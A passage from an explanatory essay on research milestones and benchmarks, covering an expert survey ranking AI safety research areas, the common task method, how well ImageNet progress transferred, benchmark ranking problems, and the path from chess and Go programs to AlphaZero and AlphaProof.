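Alon also asks his own students to wait three months before committing to a problem, since a week spent choosing can save months later. He expects plans to change. A researcher heading for answer B often enters a period when nothing makes sense, which Alon calls "the cloud", and notices a different problem, C. If C is more interesting and more feasible, the researcher can pursue it instead. Alon wants people to trust their own sense of what is interesting, but safety researchers have less freedom to do this because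 a milestone also has to help with the target problem, and a fascinating problem C might not.

### How experts rate the options

A few groups have asked experts to score research problems on something like Alon's two axes. The most detailed survey for AI safety is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), who collected answers between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided technical research into 105 areas and asked people to rate the importance and tractability of the ones they knew on five-point scales. The importance rating measured how strongly people agreed that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.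 *Expert Survey* multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Model organisms (models with a deliberate fault) | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 | 22 |
| Debate (AI systems argue before a human judge) | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
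| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | 39 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |
| Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 | 65 |

Testing and monitoring ranked high, while theory ranked low. Eliciting latent knowledge scored higher for importance than model organisms or debate but ranked below both overall, because raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger, multi-year programmes, and they acknowledge that their definitions count against long-term work.

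The exact ranks mean little. Only 53 people took part, about a tenth of those invited, and the top area's perfect score for importance came from just three of them. Participants chose which areas to rate, so some probably rated their own. Averages can also hide disagreement. AI architectures designed to make proofs of safety possible averaged 3.92 for importance, but the 12 ratings varied so widely that some must have been at the bottom of the scale and others at the top.

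Multiplying the scores is also a problem, because importance is rated for solving an area completely, while tractability is rated for making measurable progress in it. If Wentworth is right, measurable progress might be worth almost nothing until someone solves the whole problem. The product would then overrate any area where progress is easy to measure but a solution is far away. Tractability can also change quickly, especially for problems suited to AI labour, so some of these ratings may already be out of date.

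AI security, which includes protecting AI systems from theft and attack, involves a similar choice. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank areas for importance and, separately, for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance. A shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Irregular, the security company whose staff led the work, notes in its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. Irregular sells some of the services the study recommends, as the study discloses. One of these, expert teams that attack AI systems to find weaknesses, is the subject of the second most cost-effective priority.

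Few sources rate problems on both severity and tractability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the severity of various risks but not their tractability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts its priorities by policy area, such as child safety or loss of control, without ranking the areas. A funder can learn from it what experts consider urgent, but would have to decide alone what to leave out.

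### Where the arithmetic misleads

All the probabilities in these calculations are guesses, and some conclusions depend on them much more than others. In the Bayes example, if a method that doesn't scale would pass the hard milestone 20% of the time instead of 5%, a pass would raise the team's belief to about 22% instead of 53%. The right figure is unknown because nobody has yet seen which alignment methods work on AI far more capable than people. The order of work depends much less on these guesses. With the other numbers unchanged, part B should come first unless its chance of success is above 96%.

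The calculations also assume that the parts are independent. Readers of *Focus on the Hardest Part First* objected that solving easy parts builds the tools and intuition needed for hard ones. If finishing A raised B's chance of success from 30% to 60%, starting with A would still take 13.6 weeks on average, but the whole plan would succeed 54% of the time instead of 27%. Over many such plans, a group would spend about 25 weeks of work per success by starting with A and about 26 by starting with B, so starting with B would no longer have a large advantage.

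Dependence does more damage when researchers want several methods to back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one method. Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many of their weaknesses. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others. The best milestone for one team therefore depends on what other teams have already done. Similarly, if the eight easy milestones are all alike, passing the second adds little to passing the first.

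Finally, a team that misses its hard milestone often can't tell whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. Steinhardt points out that an experiment usually tries one of perhaps a thousand ways to carry out an idea, so its failure is little evidence against the other 999. Some researchers limit their time on exploratory work so that they don't try them all. Steinhardt asks why each attempt failed, then looks for an argument that rules out every version of the idea. He doesn't count a feeling that the idea won't work as an argument. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it must fail, and if he can't, he often becomes more optimistic about it.

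## Setting a shared test for a whole field: ImageNet

When a team chooses its own milestone, it usually also chooses how to score it, so outsiders can't easily compare the result with anyone else's. By the mid-1980s this had become a serious problem in speech and language research. The US defence officials who paid for much of that research responded by making rival groups work on the same data and compete on the same score. Other fields copied this arrangement, most famously with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare programs for recognising objects. Researchers have since examined how useful the progress on ImageNet was, so it offers unusually good evidence about *transfer*, which is when progress on a milestone carries over to other problems.

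### The common task method

*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how language researchers worked before they had shared tests. At the end of each grant, they would declare its problems solved and ask for money to attack something more ambitious. Kenneth Church recalls that when he was preparing an early paper on a program that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that others had already solved this problem and everything else in syntax. He presented the work in 1988 anyway, and the audience was pleased to see something that worked. By then the AI boom of his student years had given way to an "AI winter", in which funders lost patience.

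Charles Wayne, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA, restored the funding by insisting on evaluation. The linguist Mark Liberman describes the resulting procedure, now known as the *common task method*, in *Reliability* on Language Log. The organisers publish a large set of training examples and an exact recipe for scoring. They hold back similar examples for the test, which a neutral body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology often runs. Under these rules, nobody can win by choosing flattering examples or describing a weak result well.

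Neither side liked the idea at first. Some of the people who wanted the technology said that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, told what to do and tested repeatedly. But funders could now see whether they were getting anything for their money, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without funding because they didn't want to miss out. According to a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the method began as a guard against fraud and turned out to be extraordinarily good at helping researchers communicate. It also helped newcomers get started. Marks hopes that a shared score would do much the same for alignment auditing.

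The method came with a change in which problems people attempted. Church and others had watched their field struggle with very hard problems, such as how words far apart in a sentence depend on each other. They argued that solving simpler tasks with the data they had was better than doing nothing. It worked, but reviewers then began to judge papers mainly by their numbers, and authors had less reason to explain why a method worked. This worries Church and Hestness, though they still prefer it to the earlier debates, which strong personalities tended to win.

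### How ImageNet was built and scored

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) observed in *ImageNet* that billions of photographs were already online, but researchers were still training and testing on small collections. They expected the next generation of vision programs to need larger, harder ones. Even the first version of ImageNet had about 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the usual well-labelled collections.

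Deng and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and contains about 80,000 noun concepts. They wanted 500 to 1,000 good photographs of each concept. Only about 10% of image search results typically showed the right thing, so they searched in several languages and gathered more than 10,000 candidates per concept. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each candidate contained the object.

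Some categories needed more checking than others. If two people agreed that a picture showed a cat and nobody disagreed, there was a 97% chance that they were right, but for a Burmese cat the chance was only 83%. The system estimated these chances for each category from a small sample, then collected votes on every image until it reached a set level of confidence. A separate group of people checked the results across 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. By 2014, ImageNet had grown to more than 14 million images.

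*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest, which began in 2010 and used a fixed part of this collection. Entrants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories, with a single one for dogs, while ImageNet from 2012 had separate categories for 120 dog breeds. The organisers collected new photographs for the test and withheld the labels, and entrants submitted their programs' answers for scoring.

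The organisers could afford only one label per image. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, so a program that answered "apple" could be right without matching the label. The organisers allowed five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched. The share of images with no match was the *top-5 error*. In the early years they also calculated two other scores. One allowed a single answer, and the other treated confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

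The target problem was to recognise objects in the world, and ImageNet narrowed it to recognising them in photographs that people had put online. This kept much of what made the problem hard, including cluttered scenes, unusual angles and categories that look nearly alike.

### The 2012 contest

The winning entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with 16.4%. Its program became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some categories since 2011, so the two years aren't strictly comparable, but progress with the older methods seems to have been slowing.

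Those methods mostly trained a fairly simple classifier on features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each small patch of an image. AlexNet learned its features from pixel colours. It was a deep convolutional network, which passes an image through many layers of small filters that it learns from examples. It had 60 million weights, and the team trained it on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once.

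ImageNet provided the training data for this result as well as the test. A network that size needs a great many examples, and ImageNet offered more than a million for free. The contest also made the result hard to dismiss, because every team had used the same data, the organisers had hidden the test labels, and the margin over the next team was almost ten percentage points. Most rivals changed their methods within a year. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winning error fell to 11.7% that year and to 6.7% in 2014.

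The organisers then moved on to harder tasks. The 2015 programme included two main competitions, which required programs to locate objects as well as name them, and a trial competition on video (ImageNet, 2015). The organisers held the last contest in 2017, but researchers kept using the photographs, especially a set of 50,000 with public labels, because anyone could test a new design on them as often as they liked.

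### Whether the gains survived a new test

Goodhart's law is a reason to worry about years of competition over the same images. A researcher who tries a hundred settings and keeps the one that scores best has partly fitted the network to those particular images. If a whole field does this for most of a decade, the later gains might not carry over to new images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recreated the ImageNet test to check whether classifiers would generalize to new images. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, that had been uploaded at around the same time, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions as before. They used the resulting 10,000 images to test models from a decade of research, including AlexNet and a version of the older methods it had beaten.

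Every model did worse, and the usual drop was 11 to 14 percentage points when each model had a single answer per image. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. With five answers it fell from 96% to 90%, which cancelled out about five years of progress. But the models finished in nearly the same order. AlexNet, for example, ranked 64th on both tests. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

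By this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%. The better model's lead would grow from 20 points to about 22.

Later models' scores fell the least. If years of fitting to the test had caused the drop, their scores should have fallen the most, because those models had been through the most rounds of tuning. Chance can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point in either direction. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder than the original ones. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

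So ImageNet scores were good for ranking models but didn't reliably predict their accuracy on other data. A small difference in how people cleaned the data was enough to move the scores by more than ten points, even though Recht and colleagues had tried hard to avoid it. This casts some doubt on claims that a model has reached human accuracy, since they compare a person's accuracy with one of these unstable scores.

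Church and Hestness describe a similar surprise in machine translation, where a score called BLEU compares a program's translation with translations by people. Tuning programs automatically to raise this score worked remarkably well, despite the obvious danger that the programs would produce bad translations that happened to score well.

The rebuilt test had the same categories and source as the old one, though, so it couldn't show whether the field had designed its networks too narrowly around ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked how different a dataset could be from ImageNet and still have led researchers to the same designs. They built one with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, like ImageNet, but made it different in most other ways. They chose categories unrelated to ImageNet's. They took images from a huge collection gathered automatically from the web,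 and used a language model to pick those whose captions best matched each category's definition. No person checked the labels, and many were wrong.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six well-known designs on this data from scratch, from AlexNet to a network published in 2022. The designs needed some adjustment to train well, so the researchers gave each the same tuning budget, with limits fixed in advance. The best reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. But the six ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the other five improved on AlexNet by roughly the same proportion as they had there.

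Six designs can be ranked in 720 different orders, so this is unlikely to be luck. Six is still a small sample, and Salaudeen and Hardt chose them because each was an influential change in design. The result is weaker evidence about the many small improvements published in between.

### Whether the gains reached practical tasks

Jack Godfrey, who worked on speech recognition, noticed a large gap between systems' performance in academic contests and their performance on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap" and blame it largely on the assumption that the test will resemble the training data. A developer rarely knows what users will do with a system, and some of the data people will use it on doesn't exist yet.

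Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, looked for such a gap in image recognition. They further trained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, on each of six practical datasets, and tuned the settings carefully. Experts had assembled the datasets for particular purposes, such as screening for eye disease in rural areas.

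Across all the models, those that did better on ImageNet generally did better on the practical tasks. Most of that relationship disappeared among models above 70% accuracy on ImageNet. For these models, the last column below shows the gain on each task, on a 100-point scale, associated with ten more points of ImageNet accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|
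| Human Protein Atlas | Classify proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 2.9 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify wild animals | 14,071 | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Identify crop diseases | 17,118 | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | Classify satellite images | 21,600 | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, then, the later designs brought almost no improvement. On the eye disease task, there was still plenty of room to improve, but the gains came from changes to the training data rather than from a better ImageNet design. Fang and colleagues had chosen several datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts public contests, so that they could compare their models with strong entries and see whether higher scores were possible. The winning entry on the eye disease task scored 0.936 on a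 measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians' grades. Fang and colleagues gained about 0.03 just by varying the colours and angles of the training images more. When they also used extra data and larger images, a network called ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while ResNet-152, a deeper version of it, reached 0.890.

### How both findings can be true

These studies trained and compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether ImageNet progress was real. Recht and colleagues tested existing models, without further training, on new photographs of the same 1,000 categories. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained all the models on a different dataset that, like ImageNet, had a million web images in 1,000 categories. Fang and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on specialist datasets of about 3,000 to 46,000 images, with at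 most 28 categories.

The extra training might explain some of the difference, because it lets every model learn the new task and could narrow the gaps between them. But it can't be the whole explanation. Fang and colleagues point to an earlier study in which Kornblith and others also trained a similar range of models further, on 12 other datasets, and found that designs that did better on ImageNet consistently did better on these too. All 12 datasets came from the web, mostly through keyword searches like the ones that produced ImageNet. Tuggener and colleagues tried 500 designs on a mixture of datasets, some of them not from the web. When they trained from scratch, ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to the results.

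The kind of data therefore seems to matter more than the training procedure. Progress on ImageNet carried over well to other large collections of web photographs, even badly labelled ones, but much less reliably to medical scans or satellite images. The size of the dataset and the number of categories may matter too, since the practical datasets were much smaller and a more elaborate design may need a lot of data to outperform a simpler one. Nobody has a rule that predicts all of these results. For example, the largest gain in the table is for microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like web photographs.

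Gains on ImageNet also became less useful over time. The early discovery that large convolutional networks work if you train them on enough data with graphics processors helped almost everywhere in computer vision. Later designs kept raising the ImageNet score, but most of the practical tasks stopped benefiting. A researcher who looked only at the ImageNet score would have seen steady progress throughout. To notice the change, someone had to measure a task that people wanted done for its own sake, and Fang and colleagues published their results more than ten years after AlexNet.

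### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, who made ImageNot with Salaudeen, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for ranking models. Models' scores rarely carry over to another dataset, even a similar one, but their ranking often does.

Suppose someone replaced a fifth of the labels in a 1,000-category test with random ones. A model that used to score 80% would now score about 64%, and one that used to score 70% would score about 56%. Both scores would be far too low, but the better model would still be ahead. Many faults in a dataset work roughly like this, lowering every model's score to a similar degree.

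Hardt thinks the field was lucky. Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data in a vault so that nobody can fit a model to it, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and ran it millions of times. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. They worked partly because a researcher with two designs only needs to know which is better. Even CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, was good enough for this. It was in effect an earlier milestone on the way to ImageNet. Researchers often tried designs on it first because this took little compute, then moved the promising ones to ImageNet. Later checks found that popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets.

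A ranking is less useful to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. The developer needs to know how often the model will fail in use, because even the safest model available can fail too often. Measured failure rates changed a lot when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test. Researchers could use a safety benchmark as successful as ImageNet to learn which of two training methods works better, but the developer might still not know whether the model is safe enough to release.

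### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as dependable as the ImageNet ones. ImageNet entrants normally trained on the same images, whereas developers train language models on much of the internet, and an outsider can't tell how much of that text resembled the test. He compares this to an exam in which some students have practised on very similar questions. A weaker model may rank higher because its training happened to prepare it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same practice by training each one a little further on the same examples from the task before testing it. This requires access to the models' weights or the developers' cooperation.

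A language model can attempt almost any task, so benchmarks combine results from many tasks into one ranking. This creates a further difficulty, because combining the results is a voting problem, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, and economists have long known that no voting rule is free of faults. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A's places add up to 4 and B's to 5, and A leads. If two weak models then join the benchmark, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth place on that task and its total rises to 6. B now leads with 5, although neither A nor B has changed.

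Averaging scores instead of places avoids this fault, but tasks on which scores vary widely then count for more. Computer manufacturers dealt with a similar problem in the late 1980s, when buyers couldn't make sense of all the speed figures. Church and Hestness describe their solution, a set of standard programs called SPEC. It measures how many times faster a computer runs each program than a fixed reference machine does, then averages the ratios. Adding another computer can't change the order of the existing ones. However, speed has natural units, and nobody has an equally good way to say how many points of legal reasoning are worth one point of chemistry. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more its ranking depends on changes that ought to be irrelevant.

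The most serious problem is that a test needs somebody who knows the right answers. ImageNet had begun to run into this even with photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, went back over 10,000 of its images and asked people to choose among several possible labels. The original workers had only had to say whether a picture contained one named object, without knowing what the other categories were. More than a fifth of the images turned out to show objects from several categories. For nearly 40%, people accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. (This is compatible with the earlier figure of 99.7%, which measured whether the named object was in the picture, not whether its name was the best label.)

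Tsipras and colleagues also showed people the labels that models had predicted. The participants accepted the best models' labels almost as often as ImageNet's own, including some that the benchmark had marked wrong. The models may therefore have been better than their scores suggested. But ordinary people could no longer tell whether a further rise in the score came from better object recognition or just a closer fit to ImageNet's quirks. An expert on dogs could still have settled some of these cases.

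Language models are now reaching the point where experts struggle too, and developers often use one model to judge another. Such judges tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this by having people check a small sample and using it to estimate the judge's bias. Hardt reports that if the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than having people check twice as many answers. A team that would need experts to check 1,000 answers without the judge would still need them to check at least 500 with it.

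## Mastering a closed game: chess and Go

In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, however strong the players are. This is one reason AI researchers kept returning to board games for half a century. Language models, by contrast, now give answers that even experts struggle to grade.

A board game is also closed, meaning the rules define every legal move and nothing outside the board affects the result. A program can easily play millions of games, and losing does no harm. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), gave similar reasons in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. DeepMind started with Pong, a 1970s video game with two bats and a ball, and for months its program couldn't win a single point. Once the program had won a few points, the team could improve it steadily.

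Chess also came with a scale for measuring progress. In the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player who is rated *d* points higher should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of the available points, so a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. A programmer could enter a program in a tournament and find out exactly where it stood among human players.

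### Chess and the racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess. He called the game the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces what happened to this idea.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", because people had long regarded chess as the highest form of human reasoning. He and his colleague Allen Newell wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, by simulating how people think.

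Chess had practical attractions too. Players had been recording their games in a standard notation for generations, so programmers had a huge supply of machine-readable data. They could test a program on published puzzles and copy its opening moves from books. Many early programmers were also keen players. Go was less familiar outside Asia, and Ensmenger thinks AI research might have developed very differently if the field had chosen Go first.

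Shannon's 1950 paper offered two ways to choose a move with limited computing power. A program could examine every move to a fixed depth, or it could look further along a few promising lines, as he thought strong players did. Shannon preferred the selective method, but he described the exhaustive one in much more detail. The exhaustive method uses a procedure called *minimax*, which assumes that both players will choose the move that is best for them.

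Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions that the program scores at +1 and 0, where higher numbers are better for White. After B, Black's replies lead to −5 and +4. Black would pick the 0 after A and the −5 after B, so White should play A. Once the program knows that A is worth 0 and has found the −5 reply to B, it can skip any other reply to B, because B is already worse than A. Programmers call this shortcut *alpha-beta pruning*.

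Minimax was easy to program, and a 1976 version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Hobbyists could tinker with one part without breaking the rest. Most importantly, it played better whenever computers got faster, so its users could show funders steady progress while much of AI had little to show. After a minimax program won a major computer chess championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used minimax to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue ran on 480 specialised chips and examined 200 million positions per second.

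John McCarthy had complained in his 1989 draft that chess programming was turning into a sport, and he repeated the complaint a month after the match. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science*, he compared chess programming to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies. He wrote that they would have done some science, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies".

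McCarthy described three habits of human players that would be useful on harder problems but that chess programs no longer had, or had never had:

- People ignore most legal moves. Early programs did too, but they sometimes ignored a good one, so from about 1969 programmers had the computer examine everything.
- People recognise that a move resembles one that has already failed. An early Soviet program could do this, but programs of the 1990s rejected the same bad moves millions of times each.
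- People divide the board into regions and think about them somewhat separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board four times as wide. He expected people to play almost as well as before, while computers would be unable to search deeply.

He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, perhaps to one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to win with better ideas. He also thought funders were part of the problem. In the 1970s he had explained to a manager at DARPA how a student's chess program contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support in his dissertation.

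Simon's goal was a machine that played well because it thought as people do, but tournaments only measured how well it played. Winning seemed to require something like human thought until minimax let machines win without it. Researchers did learn something from this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess". But the field had spent decades refining a method that, in Ensmenger's account, had little use elsewhere and produced few theoretical insights. He blames the way minimax came to define computer chess more than the game itself.

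### Why chess methods failed on Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it.

Chess and Go are difficult for a computer partly because they have so many possible moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves for a typical chess position and about 250 for a typical Go position. That makes about 1.5 million ways to play the next four moves in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go.

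Judging the positions at the end of each line is a more serious difficulty. A chess program can make a rough estimate of who is ahead by counting pieces, with one point for a pawn and nine for a queen. In Go every stone is worth the same, and the strength of a position depends on the patterns the stones form. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody found good rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn how to do it. The best programs before 2016 partly avoided the problem by playing each position out to the end many times with quick, rough moves and counting the wins. This brought them to the level of a strong amateur.

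Hassabis saw Go's resistance to chess methods as a reason to choose it. He told the Stanford audience that reaching champion level was an aside. He was interested in Go because any method that could reach that level would probably be new and might work on other problems. Chess researchers had found a way to win without solving the problem Simon cared about. Decades of failure on Go suggested that it had no such shortcut, at least with the computers of the time.

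### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, treated the board as a 19 by 19 image and analysed it with deep convolutional networks like AlexNet. Such networks had already worked well on photographs, and they now helped with an unrelated problem. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet, co-wrote the AlphaGo paper.

The first network suggested moves. The team trained it on 30 million positions from games on an internet server, and it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Its suggestions let AlphaGo concentrate on a few plausible moves out of 250.

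Predicting expert moves is different from winning, so the team made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted its weights to make moves from wins more likely and moves from losses less likely. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards by trial and error. The new copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

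Another network evaluated positions by predicting who would win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so 200 positions from one game contain much less information than 200 from different games. The team therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these positions, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, but few fields can generate 30 million new examples with known outcomes when they lack data.

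AlphaGo combined these parts in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a growing tree of possible continuations. At each branch it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move so far. The other is a bonus proportional to

*P* ÷ (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the probability that the first network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose move A has an average value of 0.50, a *P* of 0.4 and nine previous tries, while move B has an average value of 0.45, a *P* of 0.3 and one previous try. If the bonus is exactly *P* ÷ (1 + *N*), A's total is 0.54 and B's is 0.60, so the search looks at B next. The bonus shrinks with each try, so B will keep getting attention only if it leads to good positions.

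When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the second network and also plays one quick game from there to the end. It combines the two results and updates the averages for every move that led to the position. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. The search worked better with suggestions from the network that imitated people than with those from the stronger, self-trained copy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

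AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul and won 4–1. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

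### AlphaZero returns to chess

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the features specific to Go. AlphaZero was given only the rules of a game and started by playing at random. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

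The training works because a search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would suggest alone. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. In the first part, *z* is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result that the network predicted. In the second part, *π* is the share of its attention that the search gave to each move, and *p* is the probability that the network had given it. The network thus learns to predict results and to imitate the search. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

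After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on minimax and decades of expert tuning. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare this to the selective search that Shannon had favoured. Researchers found this better way to play chess by working on Go, where minimax didn't work.

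McCarthy would have been only partly satisfied with AlphaZero. It needed far fewer positions to choose a move, but its four hours of training used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games, so the computation had largely moved from playing to learning. He was also only half right about Go. Programs did have to ignore most moves, as he expected, but nobody had to program AlphaGo to divide the board into regions, which he had considered absolutely necessary.

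### Whether Go led to scientific results

Hassabis writes that he knew at the moment of AlphaGo's victory in Seoul that the technology was ready for science, and that the match "catalyzed breakthroughs" in fields from mathematics to biology. He has an interest in this account, since he runs Google DeepMind and published it on the company's website for the match's tenth anniversary. But readers can check parts of it against descriptions of how the later systems work.

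The claim holds up best for AlphaProof, which writes machine-checked proofs in a formal language called Lean. Hassabis calls it the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's design, and Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof treats a proof as a kind of one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a step of reasoning. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and evaluates positions, a tree search uses both, and the network learns from the results. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs.

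The team still had to add a lot to handle mathematics. A Go player chooses from at most 361 moves, but the next step of a proof has no such limit, so AlphaProof's network writes each step as text, after training on about 300 billion word fragments of code and mathematics. Every game of Go also starts from the same empty board, whereas mathematics has no single starting point from which a program could reach everything else. The team therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal ones. Even bad translations were useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them.

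At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard, although it took days and human contestants have hours. Programs related to AlphaZero have also found more efficient ways to sort lists and multiply matrices. A computer can check the answers to all these problems, so they are closed in much the same way as Go.

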